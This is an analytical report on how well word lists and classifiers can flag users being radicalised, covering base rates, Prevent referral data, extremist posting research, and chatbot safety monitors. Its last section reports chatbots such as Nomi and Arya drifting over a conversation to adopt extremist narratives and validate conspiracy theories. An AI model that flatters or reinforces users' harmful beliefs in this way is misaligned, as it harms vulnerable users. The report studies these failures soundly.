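A company could perhaps make its flags more accurate by combining the lexicon with signs of risk that researchers have found among known terrorists. A sign is useful only if it is rarer among other people, which studies of extremists alone cannot show. For *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) therefore asked 2,108 people from the general population about indicators drawn from research on lone-actor terrorists, and compared their answers with data on 125 such terrorists.

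People may not admit to sensitive things, so the researchers also tried an indirect method called the unmatched count technique. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. Participants report only how many statements apply to them, which should encourage honesty. The difference between the groups' averages is the estimated share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. In this study the estimates were too low, and direct questions worked better. Clemmow and colleagues found several significant differences between the terrorists and the general population, so some indicators are informative.

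How strongly a sign suggests that a user is at risk depends on how many times more common it is among at-risk users than among other users. Suppose 60% of at-risk users mention being isolated, compared with 20% of other users. That is a big difference by the standards of social science, but it only triples the odds that a user who mentions isolation is at risk, from one in 10,000 to about three in 10,000. Four such signs would bring the chance to about 0.8% if they were independent. Signs such as isolation, unemployment and low mood often occur together, so four of them would raise the chance by less than that.

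### What a second look adds

Companies rarely need to act on a lexicon's flag alone. Staff or a contextual classifier can check it first, as OpenAI's reviewers do with some conversations. Suppose this second stage has 90% recall and 95% specificity, and examines only the 10,097 users whom the lexicon flagged.

| | At-risk users | Innocent users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
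| Flagged by the lexicon | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Still flagged after review | 88 | 500 | 15% |

The review removes 95% of the false flags but also loses ten at-risk users. It multiplies the odds that a flagged user is at risk by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. A second review of the same quality would raise precision to 76% if its errors were independent of the first review's.

Reviewers who are right about 95% of innocent users in general would probably be less accurate with those the lexicon flags, because it has already filtered out the innocent users who are easy to recognise. They may do much worse with somebody who is writing a novel in the voice of a recruiter, because the text that misled the lexicon can also mislead a person. Suppose that 2,000 of the 9,999 false flags are hard cases like this, and that reviewers get half of them wrong and 5% of the rest. About 1,400 innocent users would then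 remain flagged instead of 500, and precision would be 6% instead of 15%.

Reviewers' judgements are more independent of the lexicon if they see information it didn't use, such as the rest of the conversation. Telling them first that the lexicon gave a user a high score could make their judgements less independent. A language model trained on labels from the lexicon would also be a poor second stage, since it may have learned the lexicon's mistakes.

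It is also unclear what error rates to expect from human experts. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review of the structured tools that professionals use, looked for studies of people in prisons and clinics and of known extremists in public records. The base rate is much higher among these people, and more background information is available about them. A tool's specificity in a prison may not hold for an anonymous user who has typed a few hundred words.

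### Evidence from Prevent

Britain's Prevent programme, which aims to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism, relies on people rather than software for the first stage. Teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives can refer anyone who worries them. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police officers assess each referral and decide whether to send it to Channel, a panel of local agencies. The panel can offer mentoring and other help, which the person can refuse.

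STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports a record 10,293 referrals to the UK's anti-terror programme in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, concerning 9,957 people. Channel panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, or 18% of referrals. According to ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*, 56% of the people in adopted cases agreed to receive support, which suggests about 1,000 people, or one for every ten referrals.

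The 18% is not comparable with older figures because officials used to count a case as adopted when the person consented and now count it when the panel decides, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). The average rate under the old method was 9%. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) gives similar totals, with over 5,700 people consenting to support out of more than 66,000 referrals since 2015.

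Critics see the low adoption rate as a failure. Bunn (2025), in *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*, reports that an independent commission found Prevent had turned away 90% of the people referred over a decade because they had no obvious ideology. That 90% is a share of referrals, not a false-positive rate. England and Wales have about 62 million people, so even if every unadopted referral in the latest year were a mistake, only about one resident in 7,300 would have been wrongly referred. Most referrals can therefore fail to become cases even when very few people are referred.

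### An unadopted referral is not simply a false positive

The Home Office's more detailed figures for the year to March 2025 show what happened to 8,778 referrals.

| Outcome | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directed to another service before reaching a panel | 4,363 | 50% |
| No further action | 2,636 | 30% |
| Discussed by a panel but not adopted | 255 | 3% |
| Adopted by a panel | 1,472 | 17% |
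| Still open | 52 | 1% |

Half of the referrals led to another service, most often in education, health or local government. Some of those people may have needed help with something other than radicalisation. But according to the Children's Commissioner for England, at least 65% of the cases that schools and colleges referred went back to education settings when the police closed the referral. The other service was therefore often the kind of place that had raised the concern, which is a reason not to count all of these referrals as successes.

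"No further action" is an even more mixed category. According to the Home Office, it includes people with no sign of susceptibility, people already receiving support through Prevent, and people too dangerous for the programme. The referrals in the last two groups were correct.

Assessors can also be wrong. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, had been referred three times by his school, and the police closed each referral without sending his case to Channel. A UK government review found that officers had largely followed procedure but that his case should have gone to Channel. Anyone scoring the referrals by their outcomes would have counted all three as false positives.

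Adoption does not prove a true positive either, because panels adopt some cases to find out whether the person is susceptible. Decisions may also be inconsistent between local authorities, and the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) says that this risk is increasing because panels are discussing more borderline cases.

For the same reasons, Prevent's figures cannot supply the missing base rate. Adopted cases come to about one resident in 34,000 a year, but they include only people whom somebody noticed. Rennolds (2026), in *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*, reports that referrals for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks fell from 286 in April to June 2025 to 183 in July to September. Officials suggested that the school holidays might be the cause. If so, the fall presumably reflects fewer teachers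 watching children rather than fewer children at risk.

A company that trained or tested a detector on adopted Prevent cases would face all these uncertainties. The 18% is also weak evidence of how well a lexicon would work, since a teacher may have known a pupil for years before making a referral.

### When is a mostly wrong flag still worth having?

A low precision does not make a flag worthless. If the next step costs almost nothing and does no harm, a company can afford to take it for 100 innocent users in order to reach one who is at risk. A chatbot might, for instance, answer a flagged message with more care and mention a support service, without telling anyone or storing the flag. The question is how much each true case costs:

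cost per true case = (cost of the step ÷ precision) + harm to an innocent user × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

At the first example's precision, there are about 102 false flags for each true case. The independent review reduces that to fewer than six. The next table compares the costs of three policies using invented prices, where a staff review costs £5 and does £2 worth of harm to an innocent user's privacy.

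| Step | Cost per flag | Harm to each innocent user | Cost per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful reply, no review | £0.01 | £0.10 | £11 |
| Referral to police, no review | £200 | £1,000 | £123,000 |
| Referral to police after review | £200 | £1,000 | £7,800, including the review |

The careful reply is worth giving if it does an at-risk user more than £11 of good on average. That seems a low threshold, although a reply that people ignore may not meet it. Review before a referral is worth many times its cost, because it keeps about 9,500 innocent users from being referred to the police. If the reviewers' errors are correlated with the lexicon's, as in the example with 2,000 hard cases, the cost per true case rises to about £20,000.

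Supporters of wide referral can argue that all these sums are small compared with the cost of a terrorist attack. The National Audit Office makes a similar comparison in saying that Prevent is not expensive. It also reports evidence that the programme helps people who receive support, but says that proving Prevent reduces terrorism is inherently difficult.

The expected benefit of a referral is limited because few at-risk users would carry out an attack and a referral would rarely prevent one. Suppose an attack costs society £1 billion, one at-risk user in 10,000 would carry one out, and a referral prevents one such attack in ten. The expected benefit per true case is then £10,000, which justifies referral at a cost of £7,800 per true case, but not at £20,000 or £123,000. If one at-risk user in 1,000 would attack, the benefit is £100,000 and referral after review is clearly worthwhile, even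 with correlated errors. Nobody knows which attack rate is closer to the truth, and the calculation leaves out the good that support may do for people who would never have become violent.

Identifying someone who is truly at risk also doesn't guarantee that they will get help. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) describes how Channel adopted the case of Ali Harbi Ali, who later murdered the MP David Amess, but let his mentoring lapse soon after it began.

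Giving a careful reply to a user flagged by mistake does little harm only if the flag has no further consequences. If a company stores the flag, adds it to others on the same account and eventually sends the total to the police, the harm to an innocent user can no longer be valued at ten pence, and the 1% precision that was enough for a careful reply is too low for a referral.

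## Do a person's words show that the person is being radicalised?

A program that recognised extremist text perfectly could still be poor at identifying who is being radicalised. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 50 are being drawn into an extremist movement. Sixty of the 1,000 write extremist messages: 45 long-standing supporters, five people who enjoy shocking others, and ten of the 50 being drawn in. The other 40 being drawn in have so far only asked questions and complained about their lives. The program correctly flags the 60 users who wrote extremist messages and nobody else, but only ten of those 60 (17%) are being drawn in, and it misses the other 40 who are.

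A person's words don't show that the person is being radicalised without further evidence that the words reflect the person's beliefs, and that those beliefs are changing or will lead to action. Müller, Harrendorf and Mischler (2022), in *Linguistic Radicalisation of Right-Wing and Salafi Jihadist Groups in Social Media*, consider radicalised talk an important factor in radicalisation but neither necessary nor sufficient for violent extremism. Researchers know more about how words relate to violence than about how they relate to changing beliefs, partly because courts keep records of convictions and there is no similar record of changes in belief.

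### Violent extremists often post less

The longest-running comparison uses posts by 99 right-wing extremists on the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The researchers knew whether each user had been violent offline. *Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens and Chermak, 2025) reviews the project's results. The non-violent users posted much more often than the violent users, stayed active for longer, and wrote more ideological posts and more posts urging others to violence.

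GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism Among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022) gives the counts from one of these studies, in which Scrivens coded a sample of 3,000 posts. The last column covers posts from a Stormfront sub-forum, regardless of who wrote them.

| | Non-violent users | Violent users | Sub-forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological content | 1,328 | 748 | 857 |
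| Personal grievances | 87 | 48 | 108 |
| Signs of mobilising to violence | 277 | 157 | 189 |
| *including* pushing others to act | 150 | 46 | 91 |
| *including* terrorist symbols, slogans or heroes | 21 | 61 | 26 |

A lexicon that ranked these groups by the amount of extremist content would put the non-violent users first. Symbols and slogans are the main exception, and a word list could easily include the slogans. But a few users could have written many of the 61 posts, and symbols and slogans were only one of the 23 signs of mobilisation that Scrivens looked for. Nine of those signs, including farewells and questions about specific targets, did not appear in any group.

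Scrivens and Chermak think the non-violent users may see themselves as ideologues who supply ideas for others to act on. Violent users have more reason to keep quiet, and former violent extremists have told interviewers that they changed their online behaviour to avoid detection. But a noticeably larger share of the violent users' posts called for violence on the forum's busiest days than on other days. One group of violent users also posted little at first, then became more active and urged others to violence shortly before they stopped posting.

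Scrivens and Chermak advise analysts to worry less about the most frequent posters and more about those who keep a low profile. This advice may help an investigator who is already looking at a small group of extremists, but it would be of little use to a company with millions of users, because many harmless people also write very little.

The project's papers draw on the same small set of users, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The data also lack the dates of the violence, so some of the posts may have been written afterwards, when the users had most to hide.

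### Talk of weapons and plans

In *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared 26 people convicted of offences motivated by right-wing extremism with 48 right-wing extremists who had no terrorism-related conviction. They already knew who had been convicted when they examined 119,473 posts written before the offences. They first coded the posts of ten people from each group by hand, and the coder did not know who had a conviction.

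| Share of posts containing | Later convicted | Not convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% |
| Threats of violence | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Advice on security and avoiding detection | 1.56% | 1.10% |
| Hateful content | 3.71% | 2.38% |
| Incitement of others to violence | 0.28% | 0.32% |
| Debate within the movement | 7.13% | 7.12% |

Mentions of weapons distinguished the groups best, although even the convicted users mentioned weapons in only about one post in 130. The groups did not differ significantly in incitement or in debate about ideology. This fits reasonably well with the Stormfront results. Urging others to fight seems to be a poor predictor of whether the writer will fight, and practical talk about equipment and plans may be a better one.

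The researchers then trained a program on posts from all 74 people to predict whether a batch of ten posts came from a convicted user. Talk of violent action raised the predicted probability. Ideology and hate speech lowered it, although the hand coding had found more hate among the convicted.

The program's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a batch of posts from a convicted user higher than a batch from somebody else, was 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5. But much of this performance came from the length and punctuation of the posts. With only the four topics that the researchers extracted from the words, the AUC was 0.58. Length may partly reflect where people were writing, because convicted users wrote 91% of the posts collected from Iron March, a forum, but only 10% of those from Discord, a chat service where messages tend to be short.

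The convictions were also for very different offences. Ten of the 26 people had committed murder or violent assault, while seven had possessed terrorism-related materials or weapons, which makes those seven people's interest in weapons less surprising. Some people in the other group may offend later, or may already have offended without being caught.

According to the University of Bath's *Potential terrorists can be identified from social media posts*, the signals appeared up to four years before the crime. The research does not fully support that headline. Brown and colleagues recommend using their method only alongside other evidence, to decide which material to examine first, and call it inappropriate for identifying individuals.

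### Leakage, fixation and other warning behaviours

*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) lists eight "warning behaviours" that threat assessors look for. The last column of the table below gives examples of evidence that a person's messages might not contain.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Possible evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | Purchases, visits to a target |
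| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | Neglect of work and friends |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as the heir to earlier attackers | Clothing, insignia |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, to test one's ability | The act itself |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity connected with the target | Travel, meetings |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to do violence | Remarks to friends |
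| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave no alternative | Loss of a job or home |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target directly | Phone calls |

Leakage is the most promising of these for anyone who monitors text, because it is a form of communication. *Introducing Digital-7* (Shrestha, Akrami and Kaati, 2020) cites studies in which 46% to 67% of attackers had leaked their intentions, with higher figures for school shooters. A company cannot work out from these figures how likely a user who expresses such intentions is to attack.

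Comparisons with people who did not attack give mixed results. Almond and colleagues describe earlier research in which terrorists and school shooters were no more likely to have leaked than non-violent people who had caused concern. Terrorists were less likely to have threatened their targets directly. Two other studies, of German jihadists and of American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority, found a link between leakage and violence.

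Almond and colleagues surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada who said they had made an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020. The strongest predictors of physical violence were pathway behaviour, energy bursts and novel aggression, each of which was associated with roughly triple the odds. Leakage and fixation were not among the strongest predictors. Respondents who had become violent showed more of the behaviours together, but those who had not also showed a fair number.

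Participants reported their warning behaviours and their violence in the same survey, so they already knew the outcome, and their memories may be faulty. Everyone in the sample had made a threat, so the results apply better to deciding which threats to take seriously than to finding at-risk users among people who have threatened nobody. Tripling the odds also changes little when very few people are at risk, as the earlier calculation for isolation showed.

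### Programs that score warning signs

The Profile Risk Assessment Tool (PRAT) automatically calculates a text's risk score from a number of variables. Shrestha and colleagues object that it leaves an analyst little or no room to interpret the result. They propose a more transparent alternative, Digital-7, with seven indicators: anger, grievance, "othering" (dividing the world into "us" and "them"), leakage, military terminology, mentions of earlier attackers, and the "dark triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

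The first six indicators each have a word list, built and scored much like those in the Grievance Dictionary. The program compares a text's scores with those of blogs and forums, some of them extremist. An analyst can then check the sentences that produced a score, or assess the indicators by hand.

Shrestha and colleagues strongly recommend reading those sentences because these lists, like other lexicons, ignore context. An essay about where Oswald got his gun, for example, would match both the leakage list and the list of earlier attackers. The researchers applied Digital-7 to manifestos by known attackers, so their results do not show how many harmless people would score as high.

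### What professionals use besides text

Specialists who assess suspected extremists use structured tools, which list what to consider but leave the judgement to a trained person. The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) combines the eight warning behaviours with ten slower-moving characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a mental disorder. VERA-2R, the revised second version of the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, covers beliefs, social context, intentions, personal history, capability and motivation. It also includes protective factors, which may make violence less likely.

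An assessor can fill in such a tool from interviews, police records and conversations with relatives. These may show whether the person owns a weapon, has violent friends or has recently lost a job. A lexicon can pick up such facts only if the person writes about them, and it cannot check them. The three strongest predictors in the survey by Almond and colleagues are largely things people do.

Kupper and Meloy coded 17 of the 18 TRAP-18 indicators from manifestos alone, and the most common warning behaviours were leakage, identification, fixation and last resort. But people write manifestos to explain themselves, often at length and after deciding to attack, while someone who is only starting to take an interest in a movement has much less to explain.

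The evidence for these tools is limited, even when they are used with fuller information. Almond and colleagues conclude from earlier research that TRAP-18 as a whole appears to distinguish terrorists from people who have not been violent, but that only a few of its warning behaviours have consistently predicted terrorist violence.

### One score or a change over time

All the comparisons so far are between different people. But radicalisation is a change within one person, so a rising score should fit the definition of radicalisation better than a high one. The next table gives invented lexicon scores for three users over seven months.

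| | January | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian of fascism | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Person being drawn into a movement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Student starting a dissertation on extremism | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

In July, a threshold of five flags the historian and the student but misses the person being drawn in. A rule that flags any rise of three points or more since January flags that person and not the historian, but it still flags the student. Measuring change avoids flagging people for a steady interest in a subject, but it cannot show why someone's interest has grown.

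A change in a person's score is also harder to measure than the score itself. If random variation gives each monthly score a standard deviation of *s*, and the errors are independent, the difference between two months' scores has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, about 41% more. A company could reduce the noise by averaging several months' scores, but it would then notice the change later.

Smith, Wakeford and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Psychological Change through Mobilizing Interactions and Changes in Extremist Linguistic Style*, tried to measure such changes on Twitter. They collected 40,053 tweets from 110 accounts that openly supported Islamic State and 215,008 tweets from 109 users of the hashtag #Ramadan. They trained a program on 4,000 of these tweets to tell support for violent extremism from ordinary writing. The program used a lexicon of Islamic State vocabulary and counts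 of function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, and was 89% accurate.

The program gave each remaining tweet a probability, *p*, of being extremist, which the researchers converted into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

They then tested whether each user's log-odds rose as their account aged. Supporters' log-odds rose by an average of 0.14 for each standard deviation of account age. This is a small change, enough to raise a tweet's probability from 50% to about 53%.

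Using function words alone, the program still told the two kinds of tweet apart with 79% accuracy, but the supporters' scores no longer rose over time. The lack of a rise matters because people choose function words largely without thinking, and Smith and colleagues had thought these words might be the more robust test of psychological change. They infer that style is more stable than vocabulary, and that combining the two is therefore more useful for measuring change. The users may instead have mainly picked up more jargon.

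The supporters' language was also more extreme in tweets that expressed anger, harm, threat and the need for collective action. But people also use such language in lawful politics. In a pilot experiment with 155 Hong Kong residents during the 2019 protests, people who wrote more in this way had stronger intentions to take collective action, such as signing petitions and joining peaceful protests. A detector that relied on such language could easily flag somebody who had just become interested in politics.

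Smith and colleagues did not know any of the users' offline outcomes. They chose the 110 accounts because the users already supported Islamic State, so the study cannot show how many people start writing in a similar way and then lose interest. They kept their word list private because others might use it to wrongly identify people as extremists.

To validate a measure of change, researchers would need to follow people from before they took an interest in a movement, including many who never joined one, and use regular interviews or questionnaires to establish when their beliefs changed. *Unifying the Extremes* (2025) examines whether changes in a person's language can signal later activity in an extremist community. This question is more practical because joining a forum is much easier to observe than a change of belief, although some people join out of curiosity and others are radicalised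 without joining anything.

### The case for language technology

Talat, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Pathways to Radicalisation*, a position paper that reports no new experiments. They argue that language technology could reduce the amount of disturbing material people have to read. It could also help researchers test theories of radicalisation and, by following users over time, identify people moving towards violent ideologies before they show the usual signs.

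They agree that classifying single posts is the wrong approach. They want researchers to look for turning points in a user's writing, as some mental health researchers already do, and to consider the user's contacts as well as videos, podcasts and memes. Programs would also have to keep up with changes in language and in each forum's rules. The incel forum Incel.is revised its terms and conditions 18 times in March 2022. Its rules discourage leakage because they allow members to celebrate a mass shooting but not to say they will commit one.

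The risks Talat and colleagues name include censorship and the use of these methods to surveil other communities or the general public. To protect privacy, they recommend removing names, restricting access to the data and collecting no more than necessary. That last recommendation is hard to reconcile with their proposed models, which need long histories of what people write, watch and share, and with whom. A company that wanted to notice a change in a few users would have to keep such histories for everyone, because it could not know in advance whose language would change.

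## Which findings carry over to conversations with an assistant?

The weaknesses of lexicons carry over from public posts to conversations with an assistant, but the published error rates do not. People write to an assistant for different reasons than they post in public, so a listed word is often weaker evidence. Conversations also lack some of the information that researchers use on social media, but they usually contain more context than a post, and the assistant can ask users what they mean.

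### How a conversation differs from a public post

| Public post | Conversation with an assistant | Likely effect on a lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Writers state their views | Users ask questions and give instructions | Lower recall |
| Most of the words are the writer's own | Users paste, translate, summarise, role-play and do homework | More false flags |
| Other people are reading | There is no audience | Lower recall, but fewer false flags from people showing off |
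| Followers, links and shares are visible | There are none | Lower recall and more false flags |
| One person wrote the text | The assistant writes half the words or more | More false flags if the program counts them, but useful context |
| The text is often short | An exchange can continue for weeks | More chances of a false flag, but useful context |

Someone who would write on a forum that migrants are invaders might ask an assistant, "Is the government hiding the real migration figures?" Dukić and colleagues write that users may encounter extremist narratives in a chat while exploring a political subject, looking for confirmation of something they already believe, or seeking reassurance before an act of violence. Users can do all of these by asking questions, and a lexicon built from statements will lack many of the phrases people use in questions. Even when a question contains a listed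 word, the user may only want to know what it means. For example, a boy who has just found an incel forum or his mother could ask, "What is a femoid?"

Pasted text and role-play cause the opposite error. A moderator may paste in 50 abusive comments and ask for a summary, or a novelist may ask the assistant to play a recruiter. The listed words then belong to somebody else or to a fictional character. Social networks often label reposts and shared articles, but users can paste text into a chat without saying where it came from.

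Conversations with an assistant have no audience, which has mixed effects on how well a lexicon works. Forum members use slogans and insider words partly to show one another that they belong. Nobody needs to prove their loyalty to an assistant, so a committed supporter may discuss the movement in ordinary language, which a lexicon may miss. People who post slogans to shock others also have less reason to do so in private, which may reduce false alarms, although some users type shocking things to test a chatbot's limits.

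On Twitter and YouTube, researchers could compare what people wrote with whom they followed. A chatbot company has no such network to analyse, so it cannot use a person's connections to flag someone at risk who writes little, or to rule out a historian of fascism whose contacts are mostly other historians.

An assistant can write much more of a conversation than the user does. In the tests by Dukić and colleagues, replies from general-purpose chatbots averaged 393 words. If a user writes 40 words and receives an average reply, the assistant has written about 90% of the exchange. Two matches in the user's message make up 5% of the user's words but less than 0.5% of the whole exchange, so a program that scores the whole exchange by its proportion of matches could easily miss them. A program that simply counts matches could instead flag too many users, because an assistant that explains a slogan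 will probably repeat it.

A user's messages and the chatbot's replies are also not independent evidence. *ShareChat* (2025) scored real conversations from five chatbot platforms for toxicity (abusive or otherwise offensive language). On every platform, users who wrote more toxic messages tended to receive more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. A lexicon should therefore score only the user's words, since scoring both sides would often count the same signal twice. A contextual classifier still needs both sides, because a message such as "Yes, exactly" can't be understood without the reply before it.

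### Two users and one lexicon

An invented example shows how these differences combine. A man writes six messages to an assistant. He first asks for help with his CV, because 30 employers have turned him down. He then asks whether local companies have hiring quotas. In the third message he writes, "My cousin says they'd take anyone before a man like me. Is he right?" The cousin has sent him some videos, and in the fourth he says everything makes sense now. In the fifth he says he has stopped seeing his old friends, who laughed at the videos and must be "part of it". In the last he writes, "You can't reason with people like that. Sooner or later somebody has to make them listen."

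A student, meanwhile, pastes in part of an essay and asks for feedback:

The author calls migrants 'invaders', as if a family looking for work were an army, and ministers 'traitors', as if a vote in parliament were a crime. He tells 'our people' to prepare for a 'day of reckoning'.

The table scores both users with the four-entry lexicon introduced at the start: "traitors" (1 point), "our people" (1), "invaders" (2) and "day of reckoning" (3). The lexicon flags a user at four points.

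| | Job-seeker | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in the user's words | 0 | 6 |
| Score | 0 | 10 |
| Flag | No | Yes |

Suppose the assistant responds to the man's fourth message by asking, "Do these videos call migrants 'invaders' or promise a 'day of reckoning'?" If the program also counts the assistant's words, the man now scores five and the program flags him. The flag may well be useful, but the assistant's question triggered it, and it would appear whatever the videos were about.

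The man doesn't ask for anything harmful in any of his messages, but somebody who read all six would notice that he moves from a personal setback to blaming a group, then drops his friends and finally hints at force. That is a good reason for the assistant to respond carefully, but it doesn't prove that he is being radicalised, because many people complain bitterly after losing out on a job, and he might want to make employers listen by suing them.

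In *JMIR Mental Health*, the psychosis researcher Morrin and co-authors describe a similar gradual change in a minority of users, whose conversations seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or suicidal crises. They point out that a user's condition can get seriously worse even if the chatbot never produces overtly unsafe text. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) builds this into its tests. One simulated user with depressive thinking has instructions to push the chatbot into agreeing that nothing will improve, without ever saying that they want its agreement. A list of alarming phrases would be a poor way to detect such a user.

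### Detectors that work on social media do poorly on chats

Researchers use the term domain shift when a detector becomes less accurate on a different kind of text. In *ToxicChat* (2023), Lin, Wang and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this for chatbots. They collected 10,166 messages people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and labelled 7.1% of them as toxic. They then tested existing detectors and a small language model trained either on six older datasets or on their own chat data.

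| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84% | 12% |
| Google's Perspective | 91% | 3% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 76% | 22% |
| HateBERT | 6% | 77% |
| Small model trained on six older datasets | 50% | 37% |
| Same model trained on chats | 76% | 69% |

Most existing detectors missed the great majority of toxic messages. HateBERT found more, but its precision was no better than random flagging. Training on chats raised the small model's F1 score from 43% to 72%. The most useful older dataset, ConvAbuse, contains abuse aimed at conversational AI systems. Training on it alone gave an F1 score of 52%, higher than training on all six datasets together. A small amount of text from a similar setting can therefore be more useful than a large amount from elsewhere.

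Part of the problem was the threshold. Perspective found only 3% of toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7. But in a trial, Lin and colleagues found that only one of 48 toxic messages scored below about 0.04. Perspective still ranked messages fairly well, although a threshold chosen for online comments was useless for chats. A company that moves a lexicon from posts to chats should at least choose a new threshold before judging the list.

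Lin and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's reply helped identify a toxic message. Adding it raised the F1 score by only half a percentage point, which could be chance. The dataset contains only the first message of each conversation, so the study couldn't measure how much a longer exchange would help. More than 99% of the messages are in English, and a toxic message is not the same as an extremist one.

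More recent studies suggest that the problem persists. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested detectors on 1,391 real conversations with AI companions, 971 of which were safe. Llama Guard 3, a language model built to check chat safety, was 73.1% accurate, and a model trained specifically on companion conversations was 73.5% accurate. Labelling every conversation safe would have been 69.8% accurate. Identifying the type of harm was much harder, with F1 scores as low as 17% when averaged over the safe category and 13 types of harm.

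*ShareChat* shows that results can also differ between collections of chats. OpenAI's moderation tool classified 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with about 6% in WildChat, an earlier collection. A second detector, Detoxify, gave substantially different results on the same ShareChat messages. A company that tests a lexicon on one chatbot can't assume it will be as precise on another, even if both are general-purpose assistants.

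### Following a conversation over time

Several recent projects look for patterns across many messages instead of judging each one separately. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) describes a program that predicts whether a conversation is heading for a safety failure. In one example, two users discuss the same technical features of vehicle anti-theft systems. One wants to prevent theft, and the other is gradually working towards asking for help with stealing a vehicle. A word list would have trouble telling the two users apart.

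By the fifth message of the harmful conversation, the program estimated the risk at 85%. The researchers then removed earlier messages one at a time. Without the first message, which gave general background, the estimate fell to 72%. Without the third, which connected particular vehicles to methods of theft, it fell to 0.4%. This shows how a program can use the connection between messages that are unremarkable by themselves, but it is a single example, and a request for help with a crime is much easier to label than a change in someone's beliefs.

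The next step is to turn many scores into one decision. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a running score called conversational risk accumulation (CRA). A session's overall score is the highest value the running score reaches:

session score = max CRA(t), over all turns *t*

The researchers choose a threshold that catches 90% of the risky sessions in a validation set, then measure how many harmless sessions exceed it. This is a sensible test when true cases are rare, because it shows how many innocent users a company would have to flag to catch a given share of them. But the score is a maximum, so it can never fall as a session gets longer. If a company applied the same rule to whole accounts, a user who wrote angrily one evening in March would still have a score at least as high in July.

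Repeated detections are more informative than a single one, but because detections cluster, five in a row are not five independent pieces of evidence. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations for risk factors for psychological harm. A factor that appeared in one reply was more likely than usual to appear in the next, and different factors tended to appear together. The researchers consider a single detection insufficient evidence of harm and see more value in repeated ones.

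Most of these programs monitor the chatbot, not the user. GAUGE, the system in *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), represents the emotional direction of an assistant's replies as a vector, **z**. It compares this with a second vector, **λ**, which it has learned from harmful and safe dialogues:

negative risk shift = cos(**λ**, **z**)

A high value means the replies are moving in the direction typical of harmful dialogues, whether or not they contain alarming words. A separate measure of the size of the risk detects conversations that stay bad without getting worse. A company can't use either measure to determine whether the user is changing.

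*UniGuard* (2026) requires the labels on its generated training conversations to describe the assistant's behaviour, so a risky request from the user is not enough to make a conversation unsafe. A detector trained this way should pass a conversation in which a user describes a growing hatred of migrants and the assistant responds well. That is the right result for a test of the assistant, but a company that used the same detector to find at-risk users would miss those to whom the assistant had responded well.

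Even a perfect analysis of the chat would miss much of what matters. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a chat history does not show how the user interprets the replies, what advice the user gets elsewhere or what happens outside the conversation. In the example above, the assistant knows about the job-seeker's cousin only because the man mentioned him.

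### What the tests of chatbots measure

The two main studies of radicalisation in chats also examine the chatbot. For ISD's July 2026 study, Dukić and colleagues held 180 conversations with ten systems, using up to ten prompts in each. The topics were antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The analysts played users at different stages, from being curious or aggrieved, to holding extremist beliefs, to wanting to act on them.

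Average risk on mainstream systems rose from 1.6 to 2.1, but the rise was very uneven. Claude's score did not change between the first and last turns. The score of Nomi, a companion app, rose by 1.5 points, about a third of the total increase across the nine mainstream systems. In some conversations, Nomi's replies rejected an extremist narrative at the start but had adopted it by the tenth turn. About one in 30 mainstream replies was high-risk, meaning it scored at least four out of five.

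No system encouraged violence. The most common harm was introducing or validating a conspiracy theory, which occurred in 121 of the 216 high-risk replies (56%). But 104 of those 121 replies came from Arya, a chatbot run by Gab, a fringe social network popular with the far right. On the mainstream systems, conspiracy theories appeared in 17 of the 54 high-risk replies, and encouragement of lawful political action was just as common. The 56% figure therefore mostly reflects Arya, but the broader finding that chatbots tend to reinforce a user's view of the world without inciting violence still applies to the mainstream systems. This is a problem for lexicons, which detect calls to violence more easily than agreement with a grievance.

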